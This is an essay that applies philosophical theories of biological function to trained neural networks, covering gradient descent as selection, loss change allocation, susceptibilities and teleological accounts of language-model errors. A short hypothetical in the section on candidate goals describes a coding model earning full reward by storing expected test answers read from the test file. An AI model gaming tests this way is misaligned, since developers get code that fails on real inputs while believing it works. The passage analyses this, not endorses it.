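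Experiments on kittens in the 1960s gave early evidence of this competition. Most cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel covered one eye of newborn kittens for several months, after which most of these cells responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Activity from the open eye must have driven out the covered eye's connections, because kittens raised in the dark, which used neither eye, kept about the normal share of cells that respond to both. So a cell has connections only from the open eye because those connections carried visual information.

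Garson argues that anyone who accepts the selected-effects theory for hearts should accept it for synapses. He points out that people accept the theory because it explains why a trait is there, separates functions from lucky accidents and allows for parts that fail, and that selection among synapses does the same three things. His argument doesn't depend on how closely selection among synapses resembles evolution. It doesn't depend on what the parts are made of either, although he offers it as a theory of biological function and does not apply it to artefacts.

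The theory needs some limit, because hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson requires selection to take place within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and this excludes rocks scattered on a beach. Rocks in a pile do wear each other down, so he adds that most members should affect most of the others. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch and so affect each other, a ratio of 0.4. For the synapses on one muscle fibre, the ratio is close to 1.

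This condition excludes some of the ways in which brains learn. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to activate another. Garson's earlier paper, *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (2012), classes such growth as "neural construction" and argues that it creates no new functions, because one connection can grow without affecting the prospects of any other. Without this condition, the theory would exclude very little. It would even give functions to the connections that sustain an epileptic seizure. Francis Crick complained that almost any account of the brain's wiring could count as a theory of selection, since some synapses always end up stronger than others.

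There is a mathematical reason to compare gradient descent with natural selection, although gradient descent looks like construction at first because it adjusts connections directly instead of choosing among ready-made ones.

### How small mutations add up to a gradient step

Suppose we make many copies of a network and add a small random change, or mutation, to every weight in each copy. Let εᵢ be the change to weight i, and gᵢ the rate at which the loss rises with that weight. If the mutations are small, the loss of a copy changes by about

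ΔL ≈ g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + gₙεₙ

Now let us combine the copies into one new network by averaging their weights, and count each copy in proportion to 1 − ΔL, so that copies with a lower loss count for more. If the mutations are independent of each other, with an average of zero and a variance of σ², the average change to weight i is

average of (1 − ΔL) × εᵢ ≈ −σ²gᵢ

The terms for the other weights cancel out because a mutation in one weight is unrelated to the mutations in the rest. The remaining term is a step of gradient descent with step size σ².

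Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, show that the link between selection and gradient descent does not require a population. They mutate a single network at random and keep every mutation that lowers the loss. They keep a mutation that raises the loss by ΔL with probability e^(−βΔL), where a larger β makes the test stricter, and otherwise undo it. As the mutations shrink toward zero, the network's path approaches gradient descent plus random noise, with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the mutations. Averaging over many independent runs removes the noise. If they reject every mutation that raises the loss, the average movement still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

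They checked this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For one network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 adjustable numbers, the average of 100 runs of training by mutation was essentially the same as the network that gradient descent produced. But in a test with a less strict rule for keeping mutations, single runs looked little like gradient descent, and only the average of 1,000 runs matched it.

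In 1970, George Price published a general equation that biologists use for changes of this kind. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, which measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other covers changes between parents and offspring. In the averaging example above, the covariance is the term −σ²gᵢ. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses the equation to describe learning algorithms and natural selection with a single law.

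The equation is too general to be a good test of function. It also describes a beach where the soft rocks wear away and the average hardness of the remaining rocks rises, so a process can satisfy the equation without giving anything a function.

The equivalence also leaves out much of evolution, including sexual reproduction, which combines mutations from two parents. It assumes tiny mutations and a fixed measure of success, whereas an animal's success often depends on what its rivals and predators are doing. Its mutations are also independent of each other, but the randomness in ordinary training comes from the sample of data used at each step, which can push many weights in a coordinated way.

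For a theory of function, the most important difference is that the mutating network keeps a change because it ran with that change and passed the test, whereas gradient descent calculates what a small change would do and makes it without trying it first. The two procedures can reach the same weights through different causes, and Garson's theory is about causes. The equivalence does help with a question of evidence, because design-fit analysis needs a process that tends to improve parts for a task, and gradient descent does this as well as a process that tries out small mutations.

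### Which effects the gradient takes into account

A network with two weights is enough to show what the gradient responds to. The network multiplies its input x by w and the result by v, so its prediction is v·w·x. Let x be 1, the target 2, and both weights 0.5. The prediction is 0.25, and a squared-error loss of ½(2 − vw)² comes to 1.53. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient on w as a product of two rates:

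∂L/∂w = −(2 − vw) × v = −1.75 × 0.5 = −0.875

The loss falls at a rate of 1.75 as the prediction rises, and the prediction rises at a rate of 0.5 as w rises. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 0.5 to 0.5875. The same calculation raises v to 0.5875. After both updates, the loss falls to 1.37.

Random mutation gives the same answer. Raising w by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0087375, and lowering w by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0087625. If we multiply each mutation by the reduction in loss it causes (negative when the loss rises), average the two products and divide by the mutations' variance, 0.0001, we get 0.875.

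Both numbers in the product concern how w affects the loss. Suppose that w·x also controls the brightness of a lamp, which does not affect the loss. The lamp gets brighter as w grows, but the gradient on w is still −0.875. The brightness is a by-product, like the sound of the heart. If v were 0, changing w would not change the loss, so the gradient on w would also be 0, but only until v changed.

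Hebb's rule would strengthen w whatever the target was, because both x and w·x are positive. Gradient descent would reduce w if the target were 0.1, because the prediction of 0.25 would be too high and the gradient on w would be +0.075. Gradient descent is more like selection than Hebb's rule is, because it changes a connection according to the connection's consequences.

The gradient is still a poor measure of how much a part matters, because it measures only the effect of a small adjustment. Once vw reaches 2, the loss and both gradients are 0, but deleting w would raise the loss to 2.

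Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss, which changes the picture in a useful way. With a penalty of ½λ(v² + w²) and λ = 0.1, the gradient on w at the start becomes

−0.875 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.825

and the first step takes w to 0.5825 instead of 0.5875. The second term depends only on the size of w, not on anything w does. A weight with no effect on the prediction therefore shrinks by 1% at every step, and after 100 steps it has about 37% of its original size. In the small network, w does not shrink away, because training settles where vw is 1.9 and the pull of the prediction error exactly balances the penalty.

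When training penalizes large weights, a weight stays large only because it keeps contributing to the prediction. This fits Peter Godfrey-Smith's version of the selected-effects theory, in which only recent selection gives a part its function. Without the penalty, a useless weight keeps its starting value, so a weight's survival is not evidence that it does anything.

### Do the parts of a network compete?

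Whether training meets Garson's condition depends on what we count as members of the population. The parts of a single network might form a population, even though one network is not a population of networks.

Suppose the network adds the results of two such paths, so that it predicts v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. The weights of the first path start at 0.5 and those of the second at 0.1. Without a penalty, each step of gradient descent multiplies all four weights by the same factor, 1 + 0.1 × (2 − prediction), so the first path's weights stay five times as large and its contribution 25 times as large. When the prediction reaches 2, the first path supplies 1.92 of it and the second 0.08. Trained alone, the second path would have grown until it supplied the whole 2. Here it stays small because the first path removes the error that would have made it grow, much as a kitten's covered eye loses connections because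 of activity from the open eye.

Parts can also help each other grow. The larger v₁ is, the more a change in w₁ affects the prediction, so the larger the gradient on w₁. Garson accepts both cooperation and competition as interactions that make a population.

The parts of a trained network affect each other, unlike rocks scattered on a beach, but not all equally. Two components that respond to the same inputs compete directly to reduce the same errors. A component that responds to Hebrew text and one that responds to DNA sequences affect each other much less. Garson faces the same difficulty with the brain. A rough estimate for one region of the hippocampus, with about 250,000 cells of the main type, puts the ratio of actual to possible interactions at only 0.08. He replies that the relevant population is only the synapses competing for one target, not the whole region. In a network, the relevant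 population would likewise be the components that could do the same job.

Unlike the losing synapses on the muscle fibre, the losing path survives and still makes a small contribution. This may not matter much, since Garson also counts cases in which one synapse grows stronger *over* another. He notes that some computer models of the brain build in competition by keeping the total strength of a cell's inputs constant, so that one input can only gain what others lose. Ordinary training doesn't fix the total strength of the weights. The paths compete because they reduce the same error, and the competition is weaker when there is a lot of error to reduce.

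### Loss Change Allocation

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, measured how much each weight in a real network contributed to the fall of the loss during training. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, gives weight i the following credit at each step:

credit = ∂L/∂wᵢ × (change in wᵢ)

A negative credit means that the weight's movement lowered the loss, and the credits of all the weights add up to roughly the total change in the loss. A weight gets zero credit if it does not move or if its movement does not affect the loss. In the two-weight network above, each weight gets −0.875 × 0.0875, or about −0.077, for the first step. The sum is −0.153, and the true change in the loss is −0.162.

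The sums disagree because the slope changes during the step. To correct for this, Lan and colleagues also measured the slope at the middle and end of each step, and at more points where necessary. In an image network called ResNet, the starting slopes alone overstated the total fall in the loss by more than a factor of ten, while the corrected figure was within 0.1% of the actual fall. The steps of ordinary training are therefore much larger than the vanishingly small ones that the equivalence with random mutation assumes.

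They applied the method to small networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. At a typical step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect were lowering the loss, depending on the network and the training procedure. Most individual weights helped at about half of the steps and hurt at the others, so the improvement didn't come from a fixed group of weights. Training succeeds because the small surplus of helpful changes adds up over thousands of steps. Since a component's credit at a single step is mostly noise, a claim that training shaped it for some effect has to rest on the component's effect on the loss over a long stretch of training.

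In one of the digit networks, about a fifth of the weights had no effect. Most of them came from pixels near the edge that are black in every training image, so they never carried any signal. The researchers used no weight penalty, so these weights kept their random starting values. They have no function on any account that defines function by training history, although someone who saw only the finished weights might try to interpret them.

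When Lan and colleagues added up the credits of whole layers in ten runs of ResNet on photographs, they found that changes to the first and last layers raised the loss overall, while changes to every other layer lowered it. They then froze the last layer at its random starting values, and the network ended with a lower loss. They suspected that the last layer had been lagging behind changes elsewhere, and tested this by basing its updates on more recent information. Changes to the last layer then began to lower the loss, while changes to the layers next to it lowered it less and eventually raised it. This is evidence from a real network that parts affect each other's progress.

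The frozen last layer is a good test for theories of function. The network cannot classify anything without it, so it has a causal role. But training never changed its random weights, and no process chose them over others because of what they did. The other layers adapted to it. On Garson's theory, those layers can have functions, but the frozen layer can't get one from training, however much the others depend on it.

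Loss Change Allocation is also a limited guide to function because it measures how much a component's changes lowered the loss but does not identify which of the component's effects was responsible. Lan and colleagues partly addressed this by calculating credits separately for each class of image, which could show, for example, that a layer had improved at recognising sevens. They also found that layers tend to improve together. In a three-layer network, learning peaked in all three layers for the same digit at the same step far more often than in a comparison with randomly shifted timing. When several layers improve at once, it is hard to tell what each contributed. Lan and colleagues did not study language models, whose layers may learn differently.

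### Choosing, rewarding and copying

Developers also select networks in the ordinary sense. They save checkpoints, test them and release the best. They try different designs and drop the ones that perform badly. The candidates differ and compete for one place, and developers keep the winner because of how it performed in the test. This meets Garson's condition more clearly than anything inside gradient descent does.

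Choosing among trained networks gives functions mainly to whole networks. Suppose a developer prefers one checkpoint because it is better at arithmetic. A neuron in it that responds to Hebrew is kept too, even though it had nothing to do with the choice. To show that this kind of selection gave a component its function, we would need evidence that the rejected candidates lacked the component, or had a worse version of it, and that this affected their scores. Such evidence is easier to find for designs. Engineers have copied the attention head from one model to the next because models with attention heads perform well, so the attention head as a type of unit has a selected-effect function even on theories that require copying. This argument doesn't extend to what a particular head learned to do.

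Some developers also delete individual weights from a finished network to make it smaller, usually starting with the smallest in magnitude. This is differential retention, but it selects weights for their size. Usefulness affects which weights remain only if useful weights tend to be large.

Reinforcement learning is more like natural selection than ordinary training on examples is. The network produces several answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. These variants actually exist, and they compete because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. Garson counts learning by trial and error as a source of functions for behaviour. In his discussion of drug addiction, he says that a rewarded behaviour can gain a function even if the underlying synapses change without competing.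 By the same reasoning, a network's habit of checking its answers can gain a function through reinforcement learning without the neurons that produce the habit gaining one.

Ruth Millikan thinks that parts get functions of the basic kind only if they belong to a line of copies. Once a network is trained, its owner can copy the weights to thousands of machines, which puts every neuron in such a line. But the owner copies the whole file, including the weights attached to pixels that are always black. Copying therefore passes on whatever functions the components already have, but can't show which components have one.

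Millikan also argues that a new structure can have a derived function, which comes from the function of the mechanism that produced it. If a chameleon's skin produces a colour pattern that no chameleon has ever had, the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of hiding chameleons by producing such patterns. Gradient descent is a tool for lowering the loss by adjusting weights, so a network's components might derive functions from it without any selection among them.

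Garson accepts derived functions, but he objects that it is often unclear which mechanism a structure gets its function from. For example, a brain region that helps people recognise written words could have come from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking any regular pattern. In a neural network, the mechanism is known to be gradient descent, but its purpose is to lower the loss, which is too general to determine what any one component is for.

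### A network that nobody trained

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file identical to the weights of a trained network. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 16 million. The two networks would give the same outputs and respond identically to every ablation, so their parts would do the same things even though only one network's parts came about through training.

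Philosophers have long discussed a biological version, in which a freak event in a swamp, such as a lightning strike, assembles an exact copy of a living man. In the 2024 *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss whether this copy's heart is for pumping blood. Under the standard selected-effects theory, it isn't, because the heart has no ancestors. Ramana thinks this is a mistake. In his view, evolution explains how something as unlikely as a heart could come to exist, but he wants to know what about the heart gives it a function.

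John suggests an answer based on how briefly an object can be described. Pieces of driftwood might happen to fit together into an almost solid ball. The shortest program that generates this pile would probably search for the arrangement that best meets a goal, here leaving no gaps. If such a program is far shorter than any other kind, the pile is well described as optimised for that goal, even if the sea washed it up by chance. He suggests that a network trained to play Go probably passes this test, because one can describe its layers, objective and training, and add corrections for the random starting values, instead of listing every weight.

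On this account the untrained copy has the same function as the original, because the numbers are the same. Steve objects that a rock is also easier to describe if we know the laws of physics and how the rock began, but it has no purpose. John replies that we should ask how much further the goal shortens the description, given what we already know. The answer then depends on what each person knows. Steve is willing to accept that several goals might shorten the description, and that there may be no single deep fact about what a thing is for.

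Go is a favourable example, because a program can generate its own training games from the rules. A language model's training text usually takes up far more space than its weights, so a description that includes the text saves no space unless one already has the text. The account also gives little basis for assigning functions to components, because the recipe "train this network on these data" generates the weights without mentioning a curve detector or any other part. To give a curve detector a function, we would have to show that describing it as optimised for detecting curves shortens the description further, and nobody in the dialogue attempts this.

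People who think functions depend on history can reasonably insist that an accidental copy of a trained network has no functions. This position has few drawbacks, since nobody will ever encounter such a copy, and they can still say that its parts have the same causal roles as the original's. A researcher needs only those causal roles to predict the copy's behavior or repair it. History matters for explaining why a network contains a curve detector. The trained network has one because detecting curves lowered the loss, while the copy has one only by chance.

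### Which accounts does training satisfy?

Training easily satisfies Larry Wright's original formula. Many weights have their values because of an effect on the loss, so those parts are there, in their present form, because of what they do. But the formula also assigns functions in cases like the gas leak.

Under a theory that requires parts to leave copies, training gives parts functions only where developers copy successful designs or use one network's weights as the starting point for the next. Under Garson's theory, it does so where components compete to reduce the same errors, if we extend the theory to artefacts and count one component's growth at another's expense as a form of retention.

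There is a good case for relaxing the population condition for trained networks. The condition is meant to avoid assigning functions to rocks, seizures and other things that last or grow without being good for anything. Training guards against this differently, because the loss lies outside the component. A component can't strengthen itself just by being active, as a connection can under Hebb's rule. An effect on the loss explains why the component is there, and effects that never affect the loss are accidents. The component can also later fail to have the effect that shaped it. Garson asks a theory of function to account for these three things, so by his own reasoning they should matter more than whether gradient descent resembles evolution.

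If gradient descent plays the role of natural selection, a component has a function only if one of its effects lowered the loss during training and so shaped or maintained the component. Ablating parts of the finished network can't establish this, because removing a last layer that was frozen during training would also hurt performance. Checkpoints and a method like Loss Change Allocation can supply some of the missing evidence.

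The causal-role account is much easier to satisfy, since it applies equally to the trained network, the frozen layer and the accidental copy. The goal-contribution account requires a goal, which training does not provide by itself. Training lowers the loss, but no one has yet shown that a low loss is anyone's goal.

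## Which goal and which environment should a component be checked against?

Barlow had to assume that seeing detail matters to insects before he could calculate the best facet width. Researchers who study a neural network know its training objective, because its developers wrote it down, and anyone with the training data can compute it. But the objective scores only the network's final output. Gradient descent uses that score to calculate an adjustment for each weight, and neither the score nor the adjustments specify a task such as detecting curves or copying a name.

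Researchers therefore have to decide which goal of the whole network matters, since the written objective is only one candidate. They also have to work out what that goal requires of the component they are studying.

### Candidate goals

Suppose a company trains a model to write programs, and the reward is the fraction of ten tests that each program passes. The developers want programs that work on any input, but a program that just stores the ten expected answers also earns the full reward. If the model has access to the test file, a component that picks out the expected answers is very well suited to earning reward but useless for what the developers want.

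The right goal to check against depends on what we want to know. To explain why training produced the component, we should use the reward as the software computed it, including its flaws, because only that reward directly changes the weights. The developers' wishes affect the weights indirectly, through actions such as writing better tests or throwing away a checkpoint that cheats. To find out whether the component makes the model more useful, we should use the developers' goal, or the users' goal if that is different.

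Training on labelled examples can have similar flaws. If people labelled many photographs of wolves as dogs, a component that helps reproduce this mistake lowers the loss. A penalty on large weights is also part of the objective, although developers don't usually want small weights for their own sake.

Many language models are trained in several stages, each with its own objective. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a long stage of predicting the next word of Internet text, followed by a much shorter stage of instruction tuning, which is meant to align the model's behaviour with people's preferences. Some developers add reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. A component that formed in the first stage might fit next-word prediction well but look badly designed for answering questions. Researchers can use checkpoints to find out when a component formed,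 and therefore which objective to compare it with.

A trained model may also pursue a goal of its own, in the sense that its actions lead to the same outcome from many starting points, even when something blocks the usual route. This goal may differ from the one that training rewarded. For example, suppose a simulated robot earns a reward for reaching its charger, which is always beside a red door during training. A network that steers towards the charger would earn the same reward as one that steers towards the door. A component that detects red would fit both goals, and we could tell the two goals apart only by moving the charger away from the door.

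The goal that the robot's network pursues is the most useful one for predicting what the robot will do in a new building. It is also the easiest to misuse, because a researcher can make almost any component look well designed by choosing a goal that suits it. Evidence for the goal should therefore come from the behaviour of the whole network, not from the component the goal is supposed to explain.

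### A component's own task

Once we have chosen an objective for the whole network, we can define what it requires of one component. Let c stand for the component's weights and r for all the other weights, and keep r at its trained values, r*. The component's own task is to minimise

L(r*, c) = the average loss over the training distribution, with the other weights fixed at r*

by changing c alone. The best design for the component is the setting of c that makes this average as low as possible.

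The rest of the network is part of a component's environment, so the component's job can change when other parts do. The two-weight network from the discussion of gradient descent is an example. It predicts v·w for an input of 1, and the target is 2. If w is the component and v is fixed at 0.5, the best value of w is 4. If v is 2, the best value is 1, and if v is −1, it is −2. If v is 0, every value of w gives the same loss, so w has no task. The objective and the data are the same in all four cases.

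The same thing happens when two paths share the work. In the earlier example, the stronger path supplied 1.92 of the target of 2, so the weaker path's task was to supply the remaining 0.08. Deleting the stronger path changes that task to supplying the whole 2, which the weaker path's trained weights don't do. Ablation thus puts the remaining components in an environment they weren't trained in.

A component's environment includes both the signals that reach it and how later components use its output. Laughlin measured the contrasts that a fly's eye meets outdoors. A component deep inside a network doesn't receive pictures or text directly, so the equivalent measurement is to run the network on its training data and record the activations that reach the component. The later components matter just as much. For example, when v was −1, the next step reversed the signal's sign, so the best w was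 negative.

This definition makes precise the intuitive idea that a part's function is what selection on the whole system requires of that part. An animal needs oxygen, for example, so its heart must pump blood. A network must have a low loss, and holding the other weights fixed turns this into a requirement on the component. Any replacement that keeps the loss equally low meets that requirement, even if it works differently inside. This idea of function doesn't involve history, so it leaves open whether training gives parts functions.

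We have some reason to expect trained components to be good at their own tasks. When the loss is at a minimum, no small change to the weights can lower it, including a change to a single component, so each component is at least as good at its own task as any slightly different version would be. But training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and the last layer in Lan and colleagues' image network changed in ways that raised the loss. Researchers should therefore test whether a component is near its best setting instead of assuming it.

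A component can be ideal for its own task in a poorly designed network. Suppose one component sends a signal to another, and each can use code A or code B. The loss is 0 if both use B, 1 if both use A, and 2 if they use different codes. If the sender uses A, the loss is lowest when the receiver also uses A, although it would be lower still if both used B. A researcher who calculated the best design for the whole network would expect the receiver to use B, and on finding that it uses A, might wrongly conclude that its function isn't to read the signal.

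The result depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the component. If the sender and receiver count as one component, the best design uses code B throughout. Researchers should therefore choose the boundary before they check the fit, and for a reason other than getting a good fit.

### How components respond to changes in the data

The training data are also part of a component's environment. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, developed a way to measure how components respond to slight changes in the mix of data, such as a little more computer code or legal text. They call this measurement a susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field.

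They begin with the amount by which the loss rises when only the component's weights move away from their trained values:

φ = L(r*, c) − L(r*, c*)

where c* stands for the component's trained weights. They then consider many slightly altered versions of the network, in which versions with a lower loss count for more, and ask how the average of φ would change if the data shifted slightly. They prove that, apart from a constant factor, the rate of change is

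χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

L is the loss on the original data, L′ is the loss on the data that the mix shifts towards, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. With this formula, researchers can estimate χ by altering the existing network's weights, without retraining it on the new mix.

The method also works for a single word in a single context. Suppose three alterations to an attention head raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. They also raise the loss on one word, by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 more than they raise the overall loss. The covariance between these two sets of numbers is about 0.00067, so the susceptibility is about −0.00067. Alterations that do more damage overall also make this word less likely, which suggests the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". They would say the head suppresses the word if the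 damaging alterations made it more likely, in which case the susceptibility would be positive.

They tried this on a small language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. They measured susceptibilities for a large sample of words and word pieces, then used a standard statistical method to find the patterns that accounted for most of the variation. The main pattern was almost the same for every head and concerned where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second.

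The next pattern separated five heads from the other eleven. Ablation experiments had already identified these five as an induction circuit, which predicts that a sequence will repeat. For example, if "Prior Art" has appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes "Art" more likely to follow "Prior" again. According to the susceptibilities, the five heads expressed such repetitions and the others suppressed them. The separation also appeared in three more training runs. A third pattern matched, less clearly, the heads that help predict closing brackets.

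The agreement with ablation is encouraging because the two methods don't simply measure the same thing. For individual words, Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a head's susceptibility and the change in loss after ablating it. But the pattern that revealed the induction circuit accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and the researchers already knew which heads belonged to the circuit. Such a small pattern would be harder to recognise in a network nobody had studied before. Baker and colleagues also warn that researchers don't yet understand well how the sampling settings affect the estimates.

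A susceptibility is closely related to a component's own task, because φ measures how well the component does that task compared with its trained setting. *Patterning* (2026) treats susceptibilities as the link between changes in data and changes in a network's structure, which is reasonable for small shifts. But if developers continued training on very different data, the other components would change too, and so would the task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility is an average over networks close to the current one and does not record what happens when training continues.

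### Ciphers and next-word prediction

The same kind of reasoning can explain the behaviour of a whole network. McCoy and colleagues call it the teleological approach, from the Greek word for a goal. They predict where a language model will make mistakes from the problem it has to solve, which they define by its training task, training distribution and architecture. They compare these mistakes to human back pain, which biologists have attributed partly to walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs.

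McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Moving every letter back by the same number decodes the message. A person who knows the rule can apply it equally well to any sentence, but the researchers predicted that a model trained on next-word prediction would do better when the decoded sentence was likely to occur in ordinary text.

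Their argument uses Bayes' rule, by which the best guess is the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, the first factor should be enough to identify the correct sentence, because only one sentence encodes to the given letters. But a network's estimate of that factor will be imperfect. Suppose the network gives it a value of 0.6 for the correct sentence and 0.4 for a wrong one, and the wrong sentence is ten times as common in ordinary text. The products of the two factors are then in the ratio 0.6 to 4, so the wrong sentence scores higher. This argument is about the problem the network has to solve, and it does not require the network to calculate the two factors separately.

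"Embers of Autoregression" (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The likely sentences came from a news site. The least likely were made by replacing some of the words with improbable ones and then shuffling the word order. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the likely sentences from a simple cipher, but only 13% of the least likely. Its accuracy at reversing the order of a list of words was 97% when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. These results are good evidence for the approach because a model that applied the rule would do equally well in both conditions.

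They also compared common and rare versions of the same task. People on Internet forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13 places, which is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2. Both models were much better at the shift of 13. But moving a letter 13 places forward or backward gives the same result in a 26-letter alphabet, so a model that confuses the two directions will still decode a shift of 13 correctly. A comparison in arithmetic avoids this problem. GPT-4 was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

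These figures are out of date, but later tests are informative because they used a model that had been trained differently. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It did far better than the older models on rare versions of tasks, and usually did about as well on them as on the common versions. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with *i*, it was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

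McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full analysis must consider every kind of optimisation that developers have applied to a system. This is reasonable, but it makes the approach harder to refute. o1 did show an effect of probability, which can be attributed to next-word prediction, but the absence of an effect could have been attributed to reinforcement learning. McCoy and colleagues also had to guess that o1 had a good deal of next-word training, because OpenAI hadn't published the details. For a stricter test, researchers could predict which effects reinforcement learning would shrink, then compare checkpoints of one model from before and after that training.

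*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, decoded a cipher correctly but repeatedly questioned its answer on the grounds that the output "does not make sense in English". Checking for sensible English is a good strategy when most hidden messages are ordinary sentences, but not when the message is gibberish. This was a single demonstration, and researchers told Quanta Magazine that negative findings about some reasoning models may not carry over to the newest ones (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

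These experiments show that the training problem helps explain what a model gets wrong. None of them looked inside a network, so they do not identify a component that favours likely sentences or show what such a component's own task would be.

### Capacities that training did not optimise separately

A model may be able to do something it was never trained to do. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko raises this problem for the brain. Neuroscientists often train a network on a task that people can do, such as recognising objects, and then compare its activity with the brain's. If the two are correlated, some conclude that the brain does the task in the same way. Elber-Dorozko objects that the brain may never have been optimised for that task.

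She imagines a scientist who finds a lightbulb, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator to explain the heat. Like the bulb, the radiator heats up when connected to electricity, but it is a poor guide to how the bulb works, because the bulb's design makes sense only as a way to produce light. Similarly, people can play chess, but evolution did not adapt their brains for it, so a program designed only for chess is unlikely to work as their brains do.

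A researcher could easily make the same mistake with a network. They might calculate the best way to decode ciphers and look for a component that matches it, although the network learned to decode ciphers only as a small part of predicting Internet text. Elber-Dorozko's argument is a reason not to invent a separate goal for everything a network can do. McCoy and colleagues would agree, since they too start from the problem the network was trained to solve.

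The task can also be too narrow. Elber-Dorozko points out that telling zebras from tigers helped our ancestors survive, but that their brains did not adapt to this task separately from the rest of vision. A model trained only to tell these two animals apart could label everything black and white a zebra. This rule would fail for people, who also have to tell zebras from chess boards and pedestrian crossings. It would also fail for an image network trained on hundreds of categories, whose zebra-related components have to work alongside everything else it learned to recognise. A researcher who checks these components only on zebras and tigers will misjudge what a good design would be.

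Defining a component's task by the average loss over the whole training distribution avoids this error, because the researcher doesn't pick out a subtask. But this definition gives the researcher only a number to minimise, and they still have to describe the component's job in words. "Detects stripes", "detects zebras" and "helps to classify animals" might all describe the same component. Elber-Dorozko calls the biological version of this the grain problem, and accepts that it has no clear-cut answer. She cites a study in which researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running three video games. They ended up with a "Donkey Kong transistor", although no engineer had designed a transistor for a particular game.

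She suggests combining evidence about history, structure and behaviour, and gives examples from biology where this has worked, such as the circuit that some birds use to locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. Researchers who study networks can also vary the inputs to test how broad a component's function is. If a component is for decoding shift ciphers in general, it should contribute as much for a shift of 2 as for a shift of 13. If it helps only with a shift of 13, the narrower description is better, and the researcher should check how often that cipher appears in the training data before working out what a good general decoder would be.

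## Can the best solution be worked out first and then found in the network?

Barlow calculated the best width for the facets of an insect's eye before he compared it with the width of real ones. Researchers can study a neural network the same way if they train it on a task simple enough to solve on paper. They work out what an ideal network would have to represent or compute, then look for it in the weights and activations. Most of this work concerns either predicting the output of a hidden process or adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

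### Predicting a hidden process

Suppose a machine is in one of two states, A or B, which an observer can't see. At each step it prints a 1 with probability 0.8 if it is in state A, or 0.2 if it is in state B, and otherwise prints a 0. It then switches to the other state with probability 0.1. Statisticians call such a process a hidden Markov model.

An observer who wants to predict the next digit starts with even odds between A and B. If the machine prints a 1, the probability that it was in A rises to 0.8. It may then switch, so the probability that it is in A for the next digit is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it prints another 1, the probability becomes

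(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.592 / 0.644 ≈ 0.92

Researchers call this probability the observer's belief state. If b is the probability that the machine is in A when it prints, the best estimate of the chance of a 1 is 0.2 + 0.6b, which is 0.644 when b is 0.74. Counting the digits isn't enough to work out b, because later digits are better evidence of the current state. A 1 followed by a 0 leaves b at 0.42, but a 0 followed by a 1 leaves it at 0.58. To predict as well as possible, an observer must keep track of b but can forget everything else about the past.

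This shows what information an ideal predictor needs, but not how a network should store it. A network could store b itself, the log odds, or some other quantity from which b can be recovered. A transformer also doesn't need to carry a summary from each step to the next, as a person hearing the digits one at a time would, because it can look back at the whole sequence every time it makes a prediction.

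Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this difference in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, and treat the presence of belief states in transformers as a hypothesis to test. Their main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states that prints one of three letters at each step. Each belief is then three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form an intricate fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A network is unlikely to produce this pattern by accident.

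They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter and recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this network) that each layer reads and adds to at each position in the text. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that came closest to the correct beliefs. A plot of these sums closely reproduced the fractal.

A regression with 64 numbers to work with can sometimes find a pattern that isn't really there, so they ran several checks:

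- They fitted the regression on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. The pattern was still clear, and the error was about the same.
- They shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one. The regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle.
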